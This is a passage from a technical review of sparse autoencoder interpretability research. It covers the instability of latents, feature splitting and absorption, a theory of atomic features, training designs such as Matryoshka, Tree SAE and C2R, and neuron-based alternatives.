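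But the most important individual latents can be among the least stable. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined five models whose activations vary mostly along a few directions. Only 5–11% of the 50 most important latents recurred between seeds (3 of 50 in GPT-2), compared with 47–63% of all latents. This is compatible with Gerasimov and colleagues' result because they measured random groups, where a few very important latents would have little weight. Researchers who want to know whether an important latent is stable therefore have to test that latent.

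Even perfect agreement on directions would not settle which latents are active. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that for some dictionaries, two encoders can be equally accurate but activate different latents on the same input. It also points out that agreement between runs is only a precondition for finding the right set of latents, since runs can agree on the same mistake. For example, Makelov and colleagues' SAEs split the order of two names in similar ways when trained from different starting points.

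### A theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues take the instability seriously but argue that a fixed set of features could still lie behind it. They assume that a model represents each text $x$ as

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the direction of an atomic feature, or atom, and $z_i(x)$ is its strength, which is never negative. The number of atoms, $M$, may be vast, but at most $K$ are present in any one text. The directions must also differ enough that someone who knew them could work out the strengths from $f(x)$.

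Under these assumptions, they prove that the atoms form the only efficient dictionary. No dictionary can rebuild every $f(x)$ exactly with fewer than $K$ active latents, and a dictionary with fewer than $M$ latents in total needs at least $2K$ active latents on some texts.

This is consistent with the example of colours and shapes, in which nine combined latents rebuild a blue square with one active latent instead of two. The example works only if blue and square always have the same relative strength. The proof assumes that every set of $K$ atoms can occur together with freely varying strengths, so one fixed direction cannot rebuild all the mixtures of blue and square. A real SAE only needs to be approximately right, so combined latents can still be worthwhile.

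Real dictionaries are also much smaller than $M$. The researchers' main result, the recovery principle, concerns which atoms such a dictionary finds. Let $p_i$ be the share of texts that contain atom $i$, and number the atoms from most to least common. The combined frequency of all the atoms that do not fit in a dictionary of $m$ latents is

$$T(m)=\sum_{j=m+1}^{M}p_j$$

A dictionary with close to the lowest possible error recovers every atom for which

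$$p_i\ge C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $m$ or $M$. Common atoms come first, and as the dictionary grows, $T(m)$ falls and rarer atoms join them. An atom that qualifies at one size also qualifies at every larger size.

The guarantee is weak in practice. Suppose the frequency of atoms falls with the square of their rank, so that the tenth is a hundredth as common as the first. If $C$ were 1, a dictionary with 4,096 latents would be guaranteed to contain only about the first 64 atoms, and one with 131,072 only about the first 360. A larger $C$ would reduce both numbers. Peng and colleagues found much better recovery in simulations, so SAEs can probably recover more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

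To explain splitting, they use the example of cats and dogs. Suppose the atoms are "pet", "cat" and "dog", and every text about a cat or a dog also contains "pet". What an SAE learns depends on how many latents it can spare for this group:

- With one latent, it learns mostly "pet", with some of "cat" and "dog" mixed in. The latent is active on both kinds of text.
- With two, it learns "pet and cat" and "pet and dog". No latent is active on all pets.
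- With three, it can learn "pet", "cat" and "dog" separately.

Peng and colleagues call the combinations molecules. The general latent disappears at the middle size and returns at the largest. But if only one latent can be active on each text, a third latent does not improve the reconstruction, because the two molecules already reconstruct both kinds of text exactly. A larger dictionary removes this kind of splitting only if the SAE also allows enough latents to be active at once.

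They also prove a version of the recovery principle for parent and child features, a case where earlier examples suggested absorption would occur. Their proof avoids absorption by assuming that a child can be stronger than its parent. If "pet" has strength 0.5 and "cat" has strength 1, full absorption would require the "pet" latent to have an activity of −0.5, but SAE latents cannot be negative. When a parent is always at least as strong as its child, absorption can still rebuild the activation exactly.

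### Testing the theory on embeddings

Peng and colleagues tested their predictions on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one list of numbers. The researchers trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on about 90 million embeddings. They allowed 32 active latents in the smallest SAEs and 128 in the largest.

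If small dictionaries contain common atoms, their latents should also appear in every larger dictionary. The researchers called such latents persistent and used a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 to find them. For Gemini, they also compared SAEs of the same size with different seeds:

| Latents | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Matched with another seed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
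| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionary had a match in each of the five larger dictionaries. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that larger dictionaries simply replace broad latents with narrower ones. More common latents were more likely to persist at the larger sizes, as the theory predicts.

Almost all directions in the smallest dictionary recurred with another seed, but about 40% of those for Gemini had no match in at least one larger dictionary. The unmatched directions may be molecules that form reliably at that size but split in larger dictionaries. If so, a latent can be very stable between seeds without being an atom.

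When Peng and colleagues compared activity instead of direction, persistence at 4,096 latents fell to 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron.

The theory also predicts that SAEs trained on different texts will share the atoms that are common in both. The researchers trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text, some of which overlapped. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched from one collection to another. They compared this with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most. At most 15% of the PCA directions matched, and usually about 1%. This shows that similar data alone do not guarantee similar directions, but PCA is a weak baseline because a small change in the data can rotate all the directions that explain similar amounts of variation.

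The most surprising prediction is that lost general latents should come back. For Gemini, Peng and colleagues looked for a latent that detects words starting with "a" and measured the share of words it found for several two-letter beginnings:

| Latents | "ab" words | "ah" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

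At the middle size, the general latent did not fire on most words that start with "ab", "ap" or "as", and separate latents covered them. The direction for "ab" was about 0.85 times the "ab" direction in the largest dictionary plus 0.36 times the "a" direction, as we would expect of a molecule, a combination of other directions. In the largest dictionary, the general latent fired on these words again, and the specific latents remained.

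The same case shows a weakness in the cut-off. The direction of the general latent at 2,048 was about 0.92 times the "a" direction in the largest dictionary, plus a little of "ah". That direction would easily pass a cosine test of 0.7, even though the latent missed three quarters of the "ab" words. Some of the 70% of directions that persist could belong to latents with similar gaps.

When the researchers allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest, the general latent for "a" no longer disappeared. Its return in the first experiment may therefore have been due more to the rise from 32 to 128 active latents than to the larger dictionary. Peng and colleagues accept that too strict a limit on active latents may be the main cause of splitting. But raising the limit to 128 also lowered persistence at 4,096 latents, from 72.6% to 58.7% for Gemini and from 69.4% to 63.6%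 for Nemotron.

The researchers also tested whether single latents could detect categories at several levels, using the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the classification of living things. On average, latents in the two largest dictionaries did best at every level. No dictionary had a latent that reliably detected a city's continent from its name alone. The input also had to include a question about which continent the city was in.

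### Where the accounts conflict

All three groups expect small dictionaries to miss features, and all found latents that recur across sizes. The combinations that Leask and colleagues found could also be what Peng and colleagues call molecules. The groups disagree about what happens to broad latents and combinations as dictionaries grow.

Latents 1289 and 23335 in GPT-2 small seem to divide enjoyment by grammar. If Bricken and colleagues are right, these may be two real features that a smaller dictionary would blur together. If the latents are instead combinations, the model represents enjoyment and grammar separately, and the SAE has joined them. Peng and colleagues would expect a larger dictionary with more active latents to have one latent for enjoyment and others for grammar. Leask and colleagues would not expect any dictionary size to be right for every purpose.

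The two later groups also disagree about which dictionary to treat as basic. Leask and colleagues described latents in a large dictionary as sums of parts like those in a small one. Peng and colleagues did the reverse. For example, they described one latent in their 4,096-latent dictionary, which responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, as a sum of separate latents from the largest dictionary. Either description can fit well without showing which units the model uses.

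The experiments are not directly comparable, because L0 grew only slightly with the size of the GPT-2 dictionaries, while the number of active latents in the embedding dictionaries rose fourfold. The combinations in GPT-2 might therefore come from too low an L0, in which case raising it could remove them. Chanin and colleagues' results on Gemma 2 2B are consistent with this, since absorption was more common in sparser SAEs. But it was also more common in wider SAEs, so adding latents alone made it worse.

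Peng and colleagues' largest dictionary may not consist of atoms either. They trained it with only one seed, and for dictionaries a quarter of its size, only 54.5% of directions matched between seeds. When they compared the largest dictionaries for the two embedding models, about 11,000 of the 131,072 latents (8%) had activity that correlated at 0.7 or higher. These latents are good candidates for features that do not depend on one model or one training run, but the status of the rest is less clear.

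Studying embedding models limits the conclusions further. An embedding summarises a whole text and is the model's final output. The activations inside a text generator also carry information about grammar, position and the next token, and later layers use them. Peng and colleagues suggest testing these activations next. Their current results show that certain directions describe embeddings reliably, but because no later layers use an embedding, the results can't show whether a model uses "pet" and "cat" as separate units.

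Interventions on text generators give mixed results. For "short", Gemma 2 2B was using a general direction for S that the SAE had put inside a latent for one word, so the gap in the general latent was a product of the tool. The separate base64 latents, by contrast, revealed a distinction that the model does represent between kinds of base64 text. Researchers may therefore have to test case by case whether a set of fragments belongs to the model. They could train SAEs with several widths, L0s and seeds on the same inner layer, then check whether changing the part the fragments share has the same effect on the output as changing the fragments themselves.

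## Can an SAE be trained so that it splits less?

Keeping a broad latent does not lower the usual training loss once narrower latents can replace it. Researchers have therefore changed the training to protect broad latents or penalize redundant ones. These changes greatly reduce absorption, but there is less evidence that they reduce splitting, and most of it comes from the first-letter tests described earlier.

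### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and require the first few thousand to rebuild the activation without the rest. A larger group that includes them must do the same, and so on up to the whole dictionary. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of group sizes, the main part of the loss is

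$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\Big\lVert x-b_d-\sum_{i=1}^{m}f_i(x)\,d_i\Big\rVert_2^2$$

Their main SAEs had groups of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents, each containing the one before, like Russian nesting dolls.

To see why this protects a broad latent, suppose the latent for positive sentiment is in the smallest group and the one for "delicious" is outside it. As before, the activation for a favourable remark with "delicious" is $u+v$. If the "delicious" latent takes over a share $\delta$ of the sentiment direction, the whole dictionary still reconstructs $u+v$ exactly. But the smallest group supplies only $(1-\delta)u$, so its squared error rises from 1 to $1+\delta^2$. Absorption lowers the L1 penalty by about $\lambda\delta$ when $\delta$ is small, so the total loss is lowest at about $\delta=\lambda/2$ instead of $\delta=1$. At $\lambda=0.1$, the sentiment latent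 keeps about 95% of its activity on "delicious".

The incentive for clean splits also weakens. The smallest group has room for few latents, so a latent for all favourable remarks is usually a better choice than one for gratitude alone. The broad latent lowers the group's error on every favourable remark, not only on those about gratitude.

The protection applies only between groups. Two latents in the same group can still split an idea or absorb one another, because no smaller dictionary has to reconstruct the input with only one of them. The last group adds 34,816 latents, more than half the total.

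The smallest group is also a small dictionary, so it should be prone to hedging. In the earlier example, the parent appeared alone in 20% of inputs and with the child in 5%, and a single latent leaned about 13 degrees towards the child. If a second latent joins it in the full dictionary, the combined error is

$$2p\sin^2\theta+q\,(1-\sin2\theta)$$

which is lowest at about 7 degrees. Nesting therefore halves the error in direction compared with a small dictionary on its own, but does not remove it.

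Bussmann and colleagues saw the benefit in a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not respond to "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a latent for female names that had no such gaps.

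They then trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest activations across a batch. With an average of 40 active latents, the results were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The nested loss also made training take about 50% longer. The drop in accuracy may matter little in practice, because at higher L0s the model predicted the next token about as well from either SAE's reconstruction.

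In other tests, which involved meaning as well as spelling, Bussmann and colleagues chose the best single latent for each of 35 classification tasks on professions, sentiment, language, code and news. Matryoshka SAEs scored higher than BatchTopK SAEs at every sparsity level, but the score combines all the tasks, so it does not show how much of the gain came from sentiment.

Another test, called spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier for professions trained on texts in which profession and gender always go together. The researchers remove the latents most closely linked to gender and check whether the classifier gets better at recognizing professions. If gender is split over many latents, removing a few leaves much of it in place. Matryoshka SAEs did considerably better than the other designs on this test. But the researchers found no significant advantage on models that play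 chess and Othello, where they knew which features to look for.

### Latents with an assigned parent

A Matryoshka SAE does not record which broad latent a narrow one refines. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, built this link into the SAE by giving every top-level latent a small SAE of its own:

$$\hat{x}=\sum_{j\in K(x)}\Big(z_j\,d_j+U_j\,\text{SAE}_j(D_j\,x)\Big)$$

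Here $K(x)$ contains the 32 most active top-level latents, and $z_j$ is the activity of latent $j$. The matrix $D_j$ reduces the activation to four or eight numbers, the small SAE activates one of its 16 or 64 sublatents, and $U_j$ converts the result back to the activation's original size. One top-level latent responded to marriage in several languages, and its sublatents included ones for divorce and engagement.

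A sublatent for "delicious" can activate only when its parent does, so it cannot turn the parent off and stay active itself. Another top-level latent could still absorb the parent. The design also allows only one sublatent per parent to activate at a time, so a remark that expresses both enjoyment and gratitude cannot activate sublatents for both.

Muchane and colleagues trained these SAEs on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, using Wikipedia articles in many languages. In the first-letter test, these SAEs showed less absorption than a standard TopK SAE, and their absorption grew more slowly with dictionary size.

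They also tested whether the SAE splits ideas by language. They translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German, then compared the eight most active latents at the end of each version. English and French shared an average of 3.8 of the eight latents in the hierarchical SAE and 3.1 in the standard one. For French and Spanish, the averages were 5.1 and 4.4. The improvement is moderate, but this test concerns meaning, unlike the letter tests.

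Reconstruction also improved, but the comparison gives the hierarchical SAE an advantage. Each of its 32 active latents can have one active sublatent, so up to 64 may be active in total, while the standard SAE is limited to 32.

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, allow more than two levels and choose the parents during training. If latent $i$ has parent $p$, its final activity is

$$f_i^*(x)=f_i(x)\,\mathbf{1}[f_p^*(x)>0]$$

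so the child can be active only when its parent is. The SAE combines this rule with a nested loss like that of a Matryoshka SAE. From time to time, training moves inactive children to parents that are often active or leave large errors.

Such a rule, like masked cosine similarity, does not ensure that parent and child are related. In one of these SAEs, a latent for expressions of time also activated weakly on political words, so a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" looked like its child.

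Cao and colleagues therefore also trained a probe to detect the inputs that activate the child, and required the directions of both the parent and child latents to be among the five closest to the probe's. Many more parent-child pairs met this condition in Tree SAEs than in the other designs, though some pairs in Tree SAEs still failed it.

The researchers tested dictionaries of 24,576 latents on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, at L0s from 32 to 80. On the first-letter tests, Tree and Matryoshka SAEs split and absorbed features at similar rates, both clearly lower than the TopK SAE's. The Tree SAE also reconstructed activations more accurately than the other two.

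One drawback is that a child latent can't activate on text its parent misses. If the sentiment latent misses "not bad at all", none of its children can respond to it. Tree SAEs also had more latents that never activated than other designs did. Halfway through training, the researchers let the latents that were still inactive activate without their parents.

Children of the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time. Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that the children represent different aspects of the parent, but fragments from an arbitrary split would also rarely be active together.

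### Penalties on redundant latents

The L1 penalty does not discourage clean splits, because it adds up activity one input at a time. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, instead use a penalty that depends on each latent's activity across a whole batch of inputs. It relies on the Minkowski inequality, which holds for any two lists of numbers $a$ and $b$:

$$\lVert a+b\rVert_2\le\lVert a\rVert_2+\lVert b\rVert_2$$

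The norm $\lVert a\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of a latent's squared activations. Latent P from earlier is active at strength 1 on 300 favourable remarks, so its norm is $\sqrt{300}\approx17.3$. If three fragments each cover 100 of the remarks at the same strength, their norms add up to $3\times\sqrt{100}=30$. The L1 total is 300 in both cases, so only the new penalty is lower for the single latent.

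Applying this to every pair of latents would also push unrelated ones together. Jin and colleagues therefore compare each latent $i$ only with its nearest neighbour $n(i)$, the latent with the most similar decoder direction. With $m$ latents in the dictionary, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\rho_i^2\,\Big(\lVert Z_i\rVert_2+\lVert Z_{n(i)}\rVert_2\Big)$$

where $Z_i$ lists latent $i$'s activity over the batch and $\rho_i$ is the cosine similarity between the two directions, or zero if it is negative. Near-duplicates with a cosine of 0.9 get a weight of 0.81, while latents with a cosine of 0.2, like the two for anger in Gemma 2 2B, get only 0.04.

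For absorption, the inequality is less helpful than it first appears. Suppose there are 100 favourable remarks and 20 contain "delicious", with all strengths equal to 1:

| Share of sentiment absorbed on "delicious" | Sum of activities | Sum of norms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 14.5 |
| One third | 114 | 14.1 |
| All | 108 | 15.3 |

The sum of activities always favours more absorption. The sum of norms discourages full absorption, but it is lowest when the "delicious" latent is a third of the way there. In general, it discourages absorption only above a threshold that Jin and colleagues derive. In their trained SAEs, 88.1% of the absorbing pairs were above the threshold, which is about 10% at their median ratio of parent to child activity.

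The cosine weight fixes this in the simple example because it is zero when the two directions are at right angles, so the full penalty is lowest when there is no absorption. But this makes the method similar to OrtSAE, a 2025 design that penalizes similar decoder directions without using the norms.

Jin and colleagues compared the designs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents and an average of 100 active. All columns except the last are averages over five seeds:

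| Design | Absorption | Latents per letter | Cosine with nearest latent | Output preserved | Correlation removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 1.10 | 0.33 | 0.962 | 0.035 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 1.07 | 0.19 | 0.960 | 0.117 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 1.06 | 0.10 | 0.962 | 0.086 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 1.04 | 0.10 | 0.963 | 0.105 |

"Output preserved" would be 1 if the reconstruction left the model's predictions unchanged. C²R reduced absorption by about two thirds without lowering this score. According to the paper's text, C²R has the least absorption, but Matryoshka has a lower rate in the table. Matryoshka also did slightly better on Llama 3 8B (0.035 against 0.041). The 95% confidence intervals for C²R and OrtSAE overlap, so the norms may add little beyond the penalty on similar directions.

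The evidence on splitting is weak. A score of 1.04 means one extra latent across the 26 letters, compared with two or three for BatchTopK, and these intervals overlap too. On Qwen3-8B, all four designs had the same score.

Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK needed three latents per letter on the same layer and with the same total number of latents, but with an L0 of 40. The training text probably does not explain the difference, because BatchTopK needed only 1.15 latents per letter when Jin and colleagues also trained it on the text collection from the earlier study. Raising L0 may therefore reduce splitting on this test about as much as changing the design.

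### Selection by effect on the output

None of these methods checks whether the model uses a latent. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* describes a way to select latents that affect the next-token prediction and reuse them in new SAEs. At each token, the score of latent $j$ is

$$\big|f_j(x)\,(g\cdot d_j)\big|$$

where $g$ is the gradient, which shows how the prediction error changes with a small change in the activation. The researchers take the 99th percentile of this score over many tokens, so that a latent can qualify even if it matters only occasionally. They then keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score.

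These latents form a core for the next training run. The researchers copy and freeze the core's encoder rows, reset everything else to random values and train a new Matryoshka SAE. They ran seven rounds on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs with 65,536 latents, and 197 latents were in the core after both of the last two rounds. In a control run with 197 random encoder rows as the core, the SAE almost stopped using the core during training.

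SAEs with the selected core did as well as or better than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several measures, most clearly absorption. They also did better on RAVEL, a test of whether researchers can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language. But their latents were much harder to interpret at the lowest L0s. The main version exempts the core from the limit on active latents, but a version with the usual limit gave similar results.

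This method selects fragments without merging them, so an important idea could still miss the 90% cut-off if its effect is spread over many latents. Surviving several rounds shows that the encoder rows remain useful, but not that a fresh run would find them, because each round starts with the previous core already in place. What the latents do can also change between rounds even though their encoder rows are frozen, because their decoder directions start again from random values.

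### Comparisons across benchmarks

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, covering more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures. At L0s between 40 and 200 on Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures. Above an L0 of 200, they often had no advantage.

As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, absorption increased in every design, but only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. Most designs also got worse at spurious correlation removal, while Matryoshka SAEs generally improved. This pattern remained when the researchers varied how many latents they removed, so it doesn't seem to arise only because a fixed number is a smaller share of a larger dictionary. The result suggests that larger dictionaries spread gender and similar ideas over more latents.

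Some of these results may not carry over to other models. On the much smaller Pythia 160M, Matryoshka had no advantage at spurious correlation removal, perhaps because the model represents professions and gender less clearly. The designs scored nearly the same on the classification tasks that include sentiment. Karvonen and colleagues also found that methods that don't use SAEs did better than SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks.

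On *SynthSAEBench*'s artificial data, Matryoshka latents matched the true features best, even when the researchers changed how strongly the features were correlated or how deep the hierarchy was. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to fit what the earlier ones left out, reconstructed the data most accurately. Cao and colleagues found that matching pursuit also had the best reconstruction in GPT-2 small but had worse splitting and absorption than an ordinary TopK SAE, so better reconstruction is not a sign of less splitting.

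### What a splitting score can show

Researchers usually treat one latent per property as ideal, but the right number is unknown even for a property like a word's first letter. If Gemma 2 2B represents capital L and lowercase l separately, two latents describe the model better than one. An SAE can also get a perfect splitting score because it is too small to have any narrow latents.

The score can also miss severe splitting. Cao and colleagues count a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 is above 0.4. If a letter splits into $k$ equal fragments with no false detections, each has an F1 of $2/(k+1)$. Three fragments would each have an F1 of 0.5 and be counted, but if there were four or more, none would be counted.

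Other measures have similar problems. The cosine between neighbouring latents is low in OrtSAE and C²R partly because their training directly penalizes a high cosine. If the model really has several features with similar directions, as Bricken and colleagues conjectured, a low cosine could mean that the SAE has merged those features or forced their directions apart.

Improving one score can also make the dictionary worse in other ways. When Jin and colleagues applied their penalty to all pairs of latents instead of only nearest neighbours, absorption fell to 0.026, less than half the usual C²R rate. But reconstruction became less accurate, and the average cosine similarity between nearest latents rose to 0.57, well above the standard SAE's.

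Researchers can test the scores on SAEs of known quality. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) does this with artificial data that has 16,384 known features. It compares a perfect SAE, made from the true directions of 4,096 features, with damaged SAEs that have random weights or shuffled decoder directions. A useful score should clearly separate the perfect SAE from the damaged ones, but passing this test would not tell us how many features a language model has for sentiment.

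### The settings that replace the cut-off

These methods reduce the need to merge latents after training, but researchers have to make new choices beforehand:

| Method | New settings |
|---|---|
| Matryoshka | number, sizes and weights of the groups |
| Hierarchical SAE | sublatents per parent, dimensions of each subspace |
| Tree SAE | number of levels, size and L0 of each, when to move a child |
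| C²R | strength of the penalty |
| Distillation | share of the total score to keep, L0, number of rounds |

The results depend on the training settings. When Bussmann and colleagues used three groups instead of five, reconstruction improved but absorption increased. With ten groups, absorption fell slightly, but reconstruction got worse and the latents became harder to interpret. Giving more weight to the larger groups made the SAE behave more like a standard one. In the distillation experiments, few latents were shared between rounds at L0s from 20 to 80, but many were at 160 and 320.

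These settings apply to the whole dictionary before anyone has seen the labels, so a researcher cannot adjust them to make one group of latents look better, as they could with a similarity cut-off. Changing them also takes more compute, because each new value requires another training run. With a Matryoshka SAE, a researcher who wants broader latents can use only the first groups without retraining, but in tests by Bussmann and colleagues, these groups explained less of the variance than separate SAEs of the same size.

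## Do methods that do not use a learned dictionary avoid the problem?

Every SAE design in the previous section requires a researcher to choose how many latents to train. Three other approaches have no list of latents. One studies the model's own neurons, another divides up its weights, and a third describes each activation in ordinary text. Each removes some causes of splitting, but researchers still have to decide which pieces belong to the same idea.

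### Reading single neurons

A neuron works much like a latent, except that it is part of the model. In most recent language models, a neuron reads the activation $x$ along two directions, $g$ and $h$, and multiplies the results:

$$a(x)=\text{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(h\cdot x)$$

SiLU is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and leaves strongly positive ones almost unchanged, so the first factor acts as a gate. The neuron then adds $a(x)\,w$ to the model's running activation, where $w$ is a fixed direction. Since $h\cdot x$ can be positive or negative, the same neuron may add $w$ on some text and subtract it on other text. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles and often interpret them separately.

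A model's developer fixes the number of neurons before training. Researchers who study neurons therefore can't produce more fragments by choosing a larger dictionary, and any two who study the same model's neurons always study the same units.

Researchers turned to SAEs because most neurons seemed to mix unrelated things, which they explained by superposition. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that old architectures and weak tools had made neurons look worse than they are. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles seemed to have one main job and about 7% seemed to have two related jobs, while 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, by contrast, Bricken and colleagues' rater could form no hypothesis about the median neuron in their small model.

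Cammarata notes that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, including how a researcher treats closely related idioms in two languages and how many weak activations they include. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so the activation cut-off determines whether it counts as a Titanic neuron or covers a broader topic. Cammarata considers the exact percentage unimportant and cares more about why things share a neuron. The proposed reason is that neurons come to detect more things in small steps during training. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

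Something like splitting also occurs between models of different sizes. Cammarata trained versions of an image model that varied 300-fold in size. Small versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. In *推翻一切！*, the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网, 2026) describes a more extreme test from the same essay, in which Cammarata cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. All ten neurons were still readable, but one replaced ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles.

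Here the fragments are clearly part of the model, since the model computes with them, so one of the objections to SAE latents does not apply. But someone who wants to know how the larger network represents cars in general still has to find all the car neurons and group them.

### Grouping a neuron's activations into modes

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire tested the idea more systematically in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%.

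They then traced which earlier neurons caused each activation and which later neurons used it, and grouped activations with similar circuits into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

Sorting a neuron's activations into modes means deciding whether two activations of one neuron stand for the same idea, whereas with an SAE researchers ask this about two latents. The answer again depends on how similar two circuits must be to go in the same group. A looser rule gives fewer modes, so more neurons seem to have one job. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that whether a neuron seems to have one meaning or several can depend on what counts as a single concept, which is partly why they group activations by circuit instead of by the meaning of the text.

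Written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would activate on a passage, but the comparison passages were random text, which is often easy to rule out. In a harder test, researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description. The simulated activations repaired 73% as much of the damage from switching the neuron off as the best possible replacement could.

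The sparsity result has drawn the most detailed criticism. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, kept the limit of a 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons (21.5% in the largest Gemma 3, compared with 37.9% in the smallest) but a larger number:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
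|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Tigges and colleagues had also left one expert untouched, the one that processes every token. When inneratom-ai counted that expert's neurons too, the share kept under the original rule rose from about 8% to about 18%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. The critics have not yet run this clustering check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

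These results concern how many neurons a person would have to read, not whether each one is readable. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, researchers would still have to group the neurons in a circuit with 286,000 active ones.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different doubt. A neuron that has one mode on ordinary text might have others on text that nobody sampled, so the post asks for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns the model has to learn within the prompt. Bolukbasi and colleagues' study of BERT, described earlier, supports the concern, since people's descriptions changed with the collection of text.

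### One idea in many neurons

A neuron can have a single role and still be one of many that share an idea. Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, using a tool called the J-lens to examine what each neuron adds to the output. The J-lens identifies the concepts in an activation using the average effect, over many tokens, that small changes at the activation's layer have on later computation (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*).

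Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Because most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact, Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are spread across many neurons but still readable. This is good for interpreting the neurons, but researchers still have to decide which ones make up a fact.

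Whether a neuron seems to do one thing or several can depend on whether it is judged by its inputs or its output. In one of their examples, a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds the name "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the man credited with writing the last of the four Gospels. The neuron's automatic description, which is based on the texts that activate it, does not mention John.

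Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give splitting and absorption in SAEs as a reason to use neurons instead. On tests of whether a verb agrees with its subject, about 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the model's behaviour, roughly as few units as with SAE latents. They also traced the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their method returned 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 by hand and sorted them into the groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude:

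| Group | Neurons | Some of their descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | English-specific; multilingual; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | English-specific; multilingual; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | none given |
| Say a capital | 4 | all mention "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | one responds to words ending in "un" |

"Capital" is divided by language even without a learned dictionary, and neither of the "Dallas" neurons is specific to Dallas. Changing a group's activity changed the model's top answer for every group except "State", which suggests that most of the groups affect the answer. Changing one "say a capital" neuron was enough to make the model name the state instead of its capital on most of 50 similar questions, so the neurons in a group do not contribute equally.

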